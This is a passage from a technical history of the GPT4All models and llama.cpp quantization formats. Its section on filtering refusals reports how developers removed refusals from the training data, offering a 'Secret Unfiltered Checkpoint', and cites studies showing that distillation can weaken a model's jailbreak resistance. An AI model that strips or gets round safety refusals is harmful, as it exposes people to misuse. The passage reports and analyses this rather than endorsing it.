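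This solved the problem of Meta's licence but not of OpenAI's terms, because GPT4All-J was still trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. Anand and colleagues repeated their warning about those terms in the same paragraph that announced the Apache licence. That licence covered only Nomic AI's own rights in the model, since Nomic AI could not waive OpenAI's.

The licence labels were also confusing. Anand and colleagues described LLaMA's licence as a "non-commercial GPL license", which is contradictory because the GPL is an open-source licence that permits commercial use. Meta had released its code under the GPL and the weights under separate non-commercial terms. LLaMA scored better than GPT-J, so Nomic AI returned to it for its next model, Snoozy, this time using the 13B size. Nomic AI's *Model Card for GPT4All-13b-snoozy* lists the licence as GPL, but a copy reposted by TheBloke, a prolific publisher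 of quantized models, lists it as Apache 2. Neither label could change Meta's terms, so a business would have been mistaken to rely on the Apache one.

AI companies have since begun to treat unauthorised distillation as an attack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not object to distillation itself, which companies routinely use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. That September, the US National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and described a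 grey market of intermediaries that disguise where requests come from.

Providers now try to stop distillation while it is happening. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The GPT4All developers, by contrast, seem to have bought their GPT-3.5-turbo answers as ordinary customers, and they published them all.

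### Filtering out refusals

GPT-3.5-turbo declined some of the million prompts, and the GPT4All developers gave conflicting accounts of what they did with those answers. Their handling matters because a model trained by imitation learns to refuse only if its examples include refusals.

In March, Anand and colleagues wrote that they had removed examples where GPT-3.5-turbo "failed to respond to prompts and produced malformed output". That could mean refusals, or only blank and broken answers. In November, they wrote that they had removed examples where it "refused to respond", along with malformed and very short answers. But the README offered a second download, called "Secret Unfiltered Checkpoint", and described its training data as containing no refusals. There would have been little reason to offer this if the ordinary model's data had contained none either. The most likely explanation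 is that the first cleaning removed some refusals but missed others, and that Anand and colleagues simplified the story in November.

The training log supports this reading. Asked for a script that fetches data from a web service, a harmless request, the model from the third run replied "I'm sorry, I cannot provide a specific answer" and asked for more details. It had presumably picked up the phrase from GPT-3.5-turbo. But the developers had not yet removed P3, so the example does not show what was in the final training set.

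Nomic AI's *Model Card for GPT4All-J* lists four versions of the model with different training data and gives each version's average score on seven reasoning tests.

| Version | Change to the training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | Original data | 58.2 |
| v1.1-breezy | Removed answers containing "AI language model" | 57.8 |
| v1.2-jazzy | Also removed answers such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer" | 58.6 |
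| v1.3-groovy | Added two more datasets and removed about 8% as near-duplicates | 58.1 |

The original data must have contained such phrases, since they were later filtered out. It included the earlier GPT4All examples, which probably contained them too. A developer who downloaded GPT4All-J from the model page without naming a version got v1.0, whose training data still included the refusals. The datasets added in v1.3 included ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which could have brought some refusals back.

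Removing refusals from the training data should make a student model more compliant. A model trained on examples of refusals learns both their wording and the kinds of request to refuse. Without those examples, it is trained on several hundred thousand requests, all answered. LLaMA had no earlier refusal training to compensate for their removal.

Experiments by other groups support the first half of this argument. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers without filtering out refusals, and found that the models' output became less toxic as the amount of training data grew. They concluded that the models had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. Models seem to need few examples to learn this. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to Alpaca-style training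 data and reports that the models became less harmful, while none of the four benchmark scores it lists for LLaMA fell by more than 0.6 points. Nomic AI could therefore probably have kept or even added refusals with little loss of ability.

How the filtering affected GPT4All's refusals of harmful requests can only be inferred, because none of the project's reports gives refusal rates for any version. The seven reasoning tests contain nothing that a model should refuse. The averages in the table vary by less than a point, so the filtering did no visible damage to reasoning.

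The filters were also crude. The phrase "As an AI language model" appeared both in ChatGPT's refusals of dangerous requests and in answers stating that it had no access to current information or no personal opinions. A filter that searches for the phrase deletes all of these answers and misses refusals that are worded differently. The student model then has fewer examples of answers that acknowledge a model's limits, which may well make it more likely to make something up.

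The developers seem to have had mixed motives. Removing one-word and broken answers was routine data cleaning. But in November Anand and colleagues complained about GPT-4's "now infamous" habit of refusing with that phrase, and they had decided that the benefits of wide access outweighed the risk of misuse.

Keeping the refusals would not have guaranteed a safe model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) by training them on 28,190 refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The models became less safe. The study suggests that distillation magnified a weakness in o1-mini, which itself complied with 3.1% of jailbreaks. It also notes that a third of the refusals were borderline answers that tried to be helpful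 while staying harmless, which may have trained the wrong behavior into the models.

Imitated refusals may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the decision to refuse depended on the opening sentence of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision developed gradually. The study suggests distillation as one possible cause of the difference, since the student learns to copy written reasoning without discovering for itself what the reasoning is for. This is only a plausible guess, because the two models differ in many other ways and no others were compared.

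Anthropic expects models made by illicit distillation to mostly lose the original's safeguards. GPT4All shows one way this can happen even when the collected answers include the teacher's refusals, because the people training the student decide which answers to keep.

### How good the models were

The first published test of GPT4All was weak. Anand and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the reference answers to a set of everyday requests, both written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct. GPT4All predicted them better than a LoRA version of Alpaca did, as measured by its lower perplexity. Every model had very high perplexity on a few tasks, so the developers capped the values at 100.

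A limit like this is reasonable, because a few tasks would otherwise dominate the average. But it hides how badly a model fails. Suppose one model has perplexities of 5, 6, 8 and 300 on four tasks, and another has 5, 6, 8 and 30,000. Their averages are about 80 and 7,500, but with perplexity capped at 100, both are about 30.

The bigger problem is that the test didn't evaluate text the models generated. It scored each model on the probability it assigned to one particular answer, so a model that assigned more probability to an equally correct answer in different words would score worse. A model could also score well by matching the style of the reference answers while getting facts wrong in its own. The test compared GPT4All with only one Alpaca variant, so it didn't show whether GPT4All was any better than untuned LLaMA or how far it fell short of GPT-3.5-turbo. Anand and colleagues called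 their own evaluation "in no way exhaustive".

From GPT4All-J onwards, the developers evaluated their models on seven standard tests of common sense and reasoning. Three of the tests offer two answers to each question and the other four mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 36%. The table compares the models with the base models they were trained from, using the average scores that Anand and colleagues published in November. Vicuna is another LLaMA model, trained on shared ChatGPT conversations.

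| Tuned model | Starting model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All 7B | LLaMA 7B | 61.0 | 60.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT4All-J v1.0 | GPT-J | 58.4 | 58.2 | −0.2 |
| Snoozy 13B | LLaMA 13B | 63.0 | 65.3 | +2.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA 7B | 61.0 | 62.5 | +1.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B | 63.0 | 63.1 | +0.1 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 75.7. LLaMA 7B started 14.7 points lower, and training it on 437,605 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model of the same generation as text-davinci-003, did not narrow the gap. Changes of less than a point are too small to mean much, so the reasoning scores of the first two GPT4All models are best described as unchanged by training.

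GPT4All-J's average score stayed close to GPT-J's, but its scores on individual tests rose or fell by more. It gained 8 points over GPT-J on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and lost 7.3 on the easier of two sets of school science questions. Anand and colleagues acknowledged that instruction tuning had lowered some scores and noted that OpenAI's researchers had seen the same thing with GPT-3.

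Nearly 90% of Snoozy's gain also comes from BoolQ, where its score rose from 68.5 to 83.3. On the other six tests it improved by an average of 0.3 points. The starting BoolQ score, from LLaMA 13B, is odd because the smaller LLaMA 7B scored 73.1. Snoozy may just have become better at giving a plain yes or no. The developers had also set out to top this table after GPT4All-J failed to, and Snoozy had the best average of any model they offered at the time, by 0.3 points.

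The training still made GPT4All much better than LLaMA at writing a script on request, as the training log shows, and that was why people downloaded it. The tests don't measure this ability, because they only require a model to choose between given answers, which untuned LLaMA already does well.

### The imitation study

In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested how much a model can gain from training on ChatGPT's answers. They named GPT4All, Alpaca and Vicuna among the projects whose approach they wanted to examine. Several of these projects had reported near parity with the model they copied, and Vicuna's makers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

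"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports training three models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA, on varying amounts of data up to 150 million tokens. The general training data came from conversations and answers already available online: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public Discord servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

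However, the models trained on the general collection did no better than untuned LLaMA on MMLU, on a programming test, or on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Adding more of the same data did not help. To test whether imitation could work for one narrow skill, Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and trained separate models on those. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly.

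| Model | Untuned | Trained on the general collection | Trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the small, narrow dataset cut the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT by 7 points, while training on the much larger general dataset widened it.

The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT used a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first 83% of the time, so the trained model had almost nothing left to learn about when to use lists. Training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine learning technique with an introduction, a list and a summary.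 ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the imitation's was wrong throughout, and a reader who did not know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart. GPT-4, which also judged the answers, rated ChatGPT slightly higher than the human raters did, but its ratings otherwise followed the same pattern.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by where a model's knowledge comes from. LLaMA 7B learned from about a trillion tokens of text, nearly 7,000 times as many as in their largest collection of ChatGPT answers. Training on those answers mostly teaches the model how to present what it already knows, and may even do harm. When ChatGPT correctly answers a question about something LLaMA never learned, the example effectively trains LLaMA to guess, because it has no grounds for the answer.

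The Berkeley group did not test GPT4All, and its training data was different. For instance, it had a large share of programming questions, whereas the group left programming out of its human comparison because crowd workers could not reliably judge it. But the starting model and the teacher were essentially the same, and both projects trained directly on the teacher's answers. GPT4All's own scores also fit the group's findings. Moving from LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 13B raised the average by 2 points without tuning, while tuning the 7B model on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers left the average roughly unchanged, so GPT4All's answers were probably most misleading when they sounded most like ChatGPT's.

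The study had limits, some of which the researchers acknowledged. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would exaggerate its lead. The researchers used simple data collection methods and never tried having ChatGPT judge the student model's own attempts, which might teach more than copying. They also restricted their conclusion to "current methods" and allowed that a much larger or better set of examples, or a stronger starting model, might close the gap.

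### What later distillation changed

By August 2023, the GPT4All developers' table already contained some evidence that better examples help. Nous Research had trained a 13B LLaMA model, Nous-Hermes, mainly on answers from the stronger GPT-4. It averaged 68.8, which is 5.8 points above untuned LLaMA 13B. Unlike Snoozy, it gained on six of the seven tests, including 14 points on the easier science questions. Some of its training data may have resembled the test questions, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation works in that case. Still, a change of style is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

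The later distillation campaigns against American companies were much larger. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, about 37 times the number GPT4All was trained on. NSA, CISA and FBI put the total across several American providers at billions of tokens, and they believe that distillation significantly shortened the time and lowered the cost for the Chinese companies to train a leading model. The accusers have an interest in this conclusion, and a shorter development time is a less exact measure than a benchmark score. But the companies probably did not go to such trouble just to give their models a more confident tone.

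The kind of data had also changed. According to the agencies, DeepSeek and others targeted particular abilities, above all reasoning, and tried to obtain the steps a model took to reach its answer. A full solution to a maths problem shows the student model a method that may work on the next problem, not just one result to memorise. Unlike the GPT4All developers, the companies also had strong models of their own to start from.

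The Berkeley group's finding has held up better than their paper's title. Training a 2023 LLaMA model on a few hundred thousand general answers did little to improve its abilities. But distillation became much more useful with a better model and far more data aimed at particular skills, enough so that providers put serious effort into preventing it.

### From training models to distributing them

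GPT4All quickly became popular, and benchmark scores had little to do with it. The project collected more than 20,000 stars on GitHub in its first week, slightly faster than llama.cpp had, and several hundred people came to a hackathon in New York three days after the release. The GPT4All-J release in April added a chat application with automatic updates and an ordinary installer for Windows, Mac and Linux, so users no longer had to type commands.

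Better-funded organisations such as Databricks and Stability AI had begun to publish open models, and GPT4All's users kept asking for compressed versions that would run on their own computers. Anand and colleagues concluded that it made little sense to compete with these organisations. They moved from training more capable models to compressing other people's, and to maintaining a chat program and programming tools that worked with all of them. By 1 August 2023, GPT4All supported more than 35 models. The three with the best scores all came from Nous Research, and the highest, at 70.0, was built on Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA.

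The chat program had over 50,000 monthly users by then, and more than a quarter of them returned every day of the week. Both figures cover only people who had agreed to share usage data, so the true number of users was higher, though those who agreed may have been the keenest. UBS's estimate of ChatGPT's monthly users in January was about 2,000 times GPT4All's figure. Other developers had built GPT4All into their own software, including PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about one's own documents without sending them to a company.

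## From GGML to GGUF: better compression formats from mid-2023

During llama.cpp's first months, an update to the program could make the quantized models on a user's disk unreadable. This happened twice in May 2023, when the developers changed the 4-bit and 5-bit formats on 12 May and the 4-bit and 8-bit formats on 19 May. In June they added much better formats, the k-quants, and in August they replaced the GGML file format with GGUF, which people still use to share models that run locally.

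### Why the early files kept breaking

A byte holds two 4-bit numbers. Until 12 May, llama.cpp put neighbouring weights in the same byte, so it had to shuffle the numbers back into order after unpacking them. The new layout, from llama.cpp's *ggml : remove bit shuffling (#1405)*, pairs the first weight in a block of 32 with the seventeenth, the second with the eighteenth, and so on. The lower halves of the 16 bytes then give the first 16 weights in the right order, and the upper halves give the rest. With four threads, the time per token for LLaMA 7B fell from 56 to 50 milliseconds in Q4_0 and from 91 to 75 in the 5-bit format Q5_0. Perplexity stayed the same to four decimal places, because only the order of the numbers had changed. The new program would have read old files as scrambled weights, so the developers made it reject them with an error message.

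A week later llama.cpp switched to the shorter 16-bit scales, which changed the position of almost everything in the file. On 20 May TheBloke replaced model files that were eight days old, according to the upload history in *New GGMLv3 format for breaking llama.cpp change May 19th commit 2d5db48* (2023).

Less experienced users were stuck. In *llama.cpp breaks quantized ggml file format*, one of them, Waldschrat, complained that nobody had supplied a conversion script and asked a model's publisher to make new files from the original weights. A volunteer made some and soon had to update them again. A script could have converted files for the 12 May change without loss, since it only had to reorder the bits. Quantizing an already quantized file is much worse, because the second rounding adds its errors to those of the first. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* warns that this can severely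 reduce quality compared with starting from 16-bit or 32-bit weights.

### What GGUF changed

llama.cpp went through five versions of its model file in its first ten weeks. The original GGML files did not even contain a version number. They opened with a bare list of values describing the model, such as its number of layers, and the program had to know from a value's position what it meant. Anyone who wanted to add an item to the list had to create a new format.

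GGUF gives every metadata value a name. According to ggml's specification, a file begins with the letters GGUF, a version number, and counts of its tensors and metadata entries. Each entry has a name, a type and a value, so "general.architecture", for example, might have the text value "llama". A program looks up the entries it needs and ignores the others, so developers can add new ones without breaking existing files. The metadata also includes the tokenizer's vocabulary, so users don't have to find a matching tokenizer file.

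A list of the tensors follows the metadata, giving the name, dimensions, number format and position of each. The weights come last. Each tensor starts at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the file specifies another spacing, so that a program can map it straight into memory.

Every quantized GGUF file must include a quantization version as well as a format, so that a program can distinguish files that use the same format name for different layouts. This was a problem in May 2023, when a Q4_0 file from 12 May and one from 20 May had different layouts.

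The switch to GGUF broke compatibility once more, and it did not guarantee that later files would always work. The specification lists several number formats that the developers have since dropped. "Single file" is also now only loosely accurate, because publishers split the largest models into dozens of parts. But the format has lasted, and the UK National Archives lists it in PRONOM, its register of file formats, as *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 users had shared over 70,000 k-quant models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and puts downloads through popular programs at more than 100 million.

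### The k-quant algorithm

Iwan Kawrakow wrote the k-quants with some help from Gerganov, and *Commit Graph* dates their addition to 5 June 2023. For a long time the only complete description was the source code. Egashira and colleagues wrote what they believe is the first formal account outside the code, and it describes the method as it stood after later improvements.

The first 4-bit format, Q4_0, takes its scale from the single largest weight in a block. K-quants search for the scale that gives the smallest total error. Most of them also store a minimum, so that the available levels cover only the range in which the weights actually lie. An approximate weight is then

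$$\hat{w}_i = s\,q_i + m$$

where s is the scale, m the minimum and $q_i$ a whole number, from 0 to 15 in the 4-bit type Q4_K.

The algorithm works on super-blocks of 256 weights. In Q4_K, each super-block consists of eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, and each sub-block has its own scale and minimum. The program first gives every weight an importance

$$a_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_j^2} + |w_i|$$

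The error in each weight counts in proportion to the typical size of a weight in the sub-block plus the size of the weight itself. Errors in large weights therefore count for more, but small weights still have some influence.

To get a starting point, the program sets m to the lowest weight in the sub-block, sets s to (max − min)/15, rounds the weights and calculates the error. It then tries 21 slightly different scales,

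$$s' = \frac{\max_i w_i - \min_i w_i}{15 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = -1, -0.9, \ldots, 1$$

and rounds the weights again with each one. A different scale can push some of the weights up or down to the next whole number. For each resulting set of whole numbers, the program calculates the scale and minimum that fit best, meaning those with the lowest importance-weighted squared error:

$$E = \sum_i a_i\,\bigl(w_i - (s\,q_i + m)\bigr)^2$$

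This is an ordinary least-squares fit of a straight line, with the whole numbers on one axis and the original weights on the other. The solution is

$$s = \frac{\sum a_i \sum a_i w_i q_i - \sum a_i w_i \sum a_i q_i}{D}, \qquad m = \frac{\sum a_i q_i^2 \sum a_i w_i - \sum a_i q_i \sum a_i w_i q_i}{D}$$

$$D = \sum a_i \sum a_i q_i^2 - \Bigl(\sum a_i q_i\Bigr)^2$$

The program keeps the scale and minimum with the lowest error of all the attempts.

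In this example, the same four weights, 0.12, −0.35, 0.07 and 0.28, make up the whole sub-block. Their typical size is 0.235, so −0.35 has an importance of 0.585 and 0.07 has 0.305, about half as much. To keep the arithmetic short, the rest of the example treats all four as equally important. The starting scale is 0.63/15 = 0.042, and the weights round to 11, 0, 10 and 15. These decode to 0.112, −0.35, 0.07 and 0.28, so only the first weight is wrong, by 0.008. The fit changes the scale to 0.0421 and the minimum to −0.3492, which gives 0.1143, −0.3492, 0.0721 and 0.2828. The three weights that had been exact are now slightly off, but the total squared error has fallen by 28%.

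Once all eight sub-blocks have a scale and a minimum, the program rounds these too. It divides the eight scales by a shared number $d_s$ and rounds them to 6-bit whole numbers S. It does the same for the minimums, using another shared number $d_m$ to get whole numbers M. The rounded scales differ a little from the fitted ones, so the program rounds the weights a final time to match them:

$$q_i = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w_i - M d_m}{S d_s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = q_i\,S d_s + M d_m$$

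A Q4_K super-block needs 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits for the values, 8 × 2 × 6 = 96 for the scales and minimums, and 2 × 16 = 32 for the two shared numbers. That makes

$$\frac{1{,}024 + 96 + 32}{256} = \frac{1{,}152}{256} = 4.5\ \text{bits per weight}$$

Q4_0 with its shorter scale also takes 4.5 bits per weight, but it stores no minimums. An older format, Q4_1, stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum for every 32 weights and takes 5 bits per weight. Rounding the scales and minimums to 6 bits therefore saves enough space to include the minimums without using more bits than Q4_0.

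Among the other k-quants, Q3_K and Q6_K have no minimums, and Q2_K minimizes the absolute error instead of the squared error. For Q3_K, the program takes out one weight at a time, fits the scale to the rest, and rounds the missing weight to match, rather than trying a range of scales. The table gives the storage of each type, calculated from the block definitions in llama.cpp's source code.

| Type | Sub-blocks | Bits for values | Bits for scales and minimums | Bits for shared numbers | Bits per weight |
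|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 | 512 | 128 | 32 | 2.625 |
| Q3_K | 16 of 16 | 768 | 96 | 16 | 3.4375 |
| Q4_K | 8 of 32 | 1,024 | 96 | 32 | 4.5 |
| Q5_K | 8 of 32 | 1,280 | 96 | 32 | 5.5 |
| Q6_K | 16 of 16 | 1,536 | 128 | 16 | 6.5625 |

(A comment in the code gives 2.5625 for Q2_K, which leaves out one of the two shared numbers.)

### Why a Q4_K_M file takes 4.8 bits per weight

The Q4_K files that users download usually mix Q4_K with other formats. Rounding does more damage in some of a model's tables than in others, so the developers give the sensitive ones more bits. The ending S, M or L (small, medium or large) in a name such as Q4_K_M indicates how many extra bits the mixture uses.

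In Q4_K_M, llama.cpp stores the output table, which turns the model's final numbers into token probabilities, as Q6_K. It does the same for two tables in half of the layers. One belongs to the attention step, which passes information between tokens, and the other comes at the end of the layer. In Llama 2 7B these tables contain about 1.12 billion of the 6.74 billion weights, or 16.6%, so the average is

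$$0.834 \times 4.5 + 0.166 \times 6.5625 = 4.84$$

This matches the figure for Llama 2 7B in llama.cpp's *quantize*, which lists 4.80 for the 70B model.

Kawrakow worked out the mixtures by experiment. In August 2023, he gave more bits to the same two tables in only the first two layers of the smaller mixture, Q4_K_S (llama.cpp, *Quantization imrovements for k_quants (#2707)*). The Llama 2 7B file grew by 0.8%, and the model's perplexity fell from 6.00 to 5.91. Further tuning and a better fitting routine lowered it to 5.88. The unrounded model's perplexity is about 5.79, so these changes removed more than half of the increase caused by rounding.

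The same revision made the name Q2_K misleading. Most of the tables in a Q2_K file are now Q3_K, and only a few are 2-bit. The new Llama 2 7B file averages 3.35 bits per weight, though it is slightly smaller than the old one and its perplexity fell from 6.82 to 6.38.

### Importance matrices and i-quants

The k-quant fit guesses a weight's importance from its size. But an error in a weight matters only in proportion to the number that the weight multiplies, and some positions in a network regularly carry much larger numbers than others. An importance matrix measures this. llama.cpp runs the unrounded model on some sample text and records the average square of the numbers that reach each column of each table. If $x_i$ is the number that weight $w_i$ multiplies, and the inputs are uncorrelated and average zero, rounding changes the output of a row of weights by an average squared amount of

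$$\sum_i \overline{x_i^2}\,(w_i - \hat{w}_i)^2$$

where the bar means an average over the sample text. This has the same form as the error E above, so llama.cpp can work the measured averages into the importance weights and leave the rest of the algorithm as it is. The file stays the same size, and users run it in the same way.

People often confuse importance matrices with i-quants, a later family of formats whose names begin with IQ. Many i-quants store weights in groups. IQ2_XXS, for example, takes eight weights at a time and replaces their sizes with the closest of 256 preset patterns. The pattern number takes 8 bits and the signs take 7, because the eighth sign follows from the others. With the scales, this comes to 2.06 bits per weight. Rounding each weight separately to 2 bits would allow only four levels, whereas a pattern can use combinations that suit how weights are distributed.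 The 4-bit i-quants do round each weight separately, but their 16 levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

llama.cpp's *Perplexity* compares many of these formats on Llama 3 8B, whose unrounded file is 16.1 GB with a perplexity of 6.23.

| Format | Size (GB) | Perplexity without importance matrix | Perplexity with importance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 6.23 | |
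| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 6.41 | 6.38 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 6.50 | 6.41 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 | 6.70 | |
| IQ4_XS | 4.4 | | 6.46 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 | 7.86 | 7.60 |
| IQ3_S | 3.7 | | 6.97 |
| Q2_K | 3.2 | 9.75 | 8.65 |
| IQ2_M | 2.9 | | 8.60 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.4 | | 14.09 |
| IQ1_S | 2.0 | | 60.69 |

Q4_K_S is almost exactly the same size as Q4_0, but rounding raises its perplexity only a little over half as much, or less than 40% as much with an importance matrix. The i-quants help most at around 3 bits, where IQ3_S does far better than Q3_K_S at the same size. When compressed to 2 GB, the model barely works.

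The importance matrices and the test passages both came from Wikipedia text, so the gains may well be smaller on other material, such as program code. For Q2_K, a matrix made from 1,000 tokens of sample text worked about as well as one made from 10 million.

Small differences in perplexity can hide changes in individual words. The developers also counted how often the rounded and unrounded versions of Llama 3 8B gave the highest probability to the same token. The two versions agreed 97.7% of the time at Q8_0, 91.9% at Q4_K_M without an importance matrix, and 71.1% at Q2_K. At Q4_K_M, about one token in twelve would therefore differ if the program always picked the most likely token. Many of these changes are harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

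Two well-known methods from outside llama.cpp, GPTQ and AWQ, also use sample text. GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, rounds a table one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the output error as possible. This requires data on how the inputs vary together, which an importance matrix does not record.

AWQ, from Ji Lin and colleagues in 2023, reduces the effect of rounding errors in the columns with the largest inputs instead of making such corrections. It multiplies the weights in those columns by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. This leaves the unrounded result unchanged, but with a factor of 2, the rounding error in those columns has only half the effect. The method works as long as the enlarged weights do not force the whole block to use a much coarser scale.

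It is hard to say how the two compare with k-quants in practice because, as Kurt points out, most academic comparisons of quantization methods use other software and leave out llama.cpp's formats.

### What the formats cost on ordinary tasks

Kurt's January 2026 study is useful because it tests abilities people want from a chat model, using one model and one procedure. He quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 13 ways, without importance matrices, and ran each version through five tests: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows ten versions, including the unrounded one. The average covers all five tests, and the bits per weight are calculated from his file sizes.

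| Format | Bits per weight | Arithmetic (%) | Instructions (%) | MMLU (%) | Average (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 16 | 77.63 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 69.47 | 2.83 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 77.48 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 69.41 | 5.03 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 78.17 | 77.63 | 63.17 | 69.23 | 6.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.57 | 79.08 | 80.14 | 63.18 | 69.92 | 6.66 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 77.41 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 69.15 | 5.12 |
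| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 77.33 | 80.26 | 62.06 | 69.17 | 4.65 |
| Q4_0 | 4.64 | 75.66 | 77.46 | 62.20 | 67.98 | 4.36 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.30 | 74.07 | 79.14 | 62.31 | 68.78 | 7.93 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 73.16 | 77.19 | 62.01 | 68.07 | 6.52 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 68.31 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 65.49 | 9.91 |

Q4_K_M cuts the file by 69% and lowers the average score by a third of a point. Q3_K_S lowers the average by four points, but very unevenly. Compared with the unrounded model, its score for choosing endings falls by only 0.6 points, while its arithmetic score falls by 9.3 points, which means 42% more wrong answers. Arithmetic probably suffers most because the model has to write out several steps, and one wrong token early on can make everything after it wrong. Choosing an ending only requires giving the right option a higher probability than the others.

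The small differences near the top of the table mean little. The arithmetic test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of a score is a little over one point. Q5_0's 1.45-point lead over the unrounded model could easily be luck, but a drop of 9.3 points could not. Kurt warns against reading much into Q5_0's lead, yet he also recommends Q5_0 over Q6_K and Q8_0 because it is smaller and scores higher. But in his own measurements Q5_0 has a worse perplexity (7.43) than Q6_K (7.35) or Q8_0 (7.33). In the developers' tests on Llama 3 8B, Q5_0 also did slightly worse than Q5_K_S, which is the same size. Anyone with enough memory for Q6_K has no good reason to choose Q5_0 for its quality.

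Kurt's descriptions of the formats also understate their size. He gives about 4.5 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 3.6 for Q3_K_L, but his files average 4.89 and 4.30. Some of his figures, including those for Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S, cover only the main block type and leave out the tables stored with more bits. His figure of 4.2 for Q4_K_S is too low even for the main block type, because a plain Q4_K block takes 4.5.

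The measured 4.89 is also a little higher than the 4.84 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times the size of Llama 2's, so its output table makes up a larger share of the model, and llama.cpp stores that table in the higher-precision Q6_K format. Repeating the earlier calculation with Llama 3.1's dimensions gives 4.89. A model's file size is a safer guide to whether it will fit in memory than the number in its name.

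If reading the weights from memory were the only limit on the speeds in the last column, Q4_K_M would be 3.3 times as fast as the unrounded model, but it was only 1.8 times as fast. Q4_0 was slower than Q6_K, although its file is 29% smaller. Kurt ran the tests on a server with two processors and 96 cores. At 2.83 tokens a second, it was reading the unrounded weights at about 45 GB a second, less than a good desktop computer can reach. Something else must have been slowing it down, perhaps traffic between the two processors, each of which has its own memory.

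Speed also depended on the type of format. Q4_0, Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M processed prompts fastest, at 88 to 97 tokens a second, but were among the slowest at writing an answer. llama.cpp probably handles them with code that suits large batches of tokens better than single ones.

The developers' measurements on a desktop computer fit the memory rule much better. In llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations (#1684)*, Kawrakow reported that Q5_K was about 20% slower than Q4_K and Q6_K about 40% slower, for models that were 22% and 44% larger. But on an ARM processor, Q3_K ran 22% slower than Q4_K despite being smaller, because its 3-bit numbers took so much work to unpack. So file size predicts speed fairly well on a home computer as long as the format is easy to unpack, and Kurt's speeds are little help in estimating a laptop's.

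His scores may not apply to other models either. The developers tested the same formats on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two Meta models of similar size and design.

| Format | Rise in perplexity, Llama 2 7B (%) | Rise in perplexity, Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Q6_K | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Q2_K | 10.8 | 56.5 |

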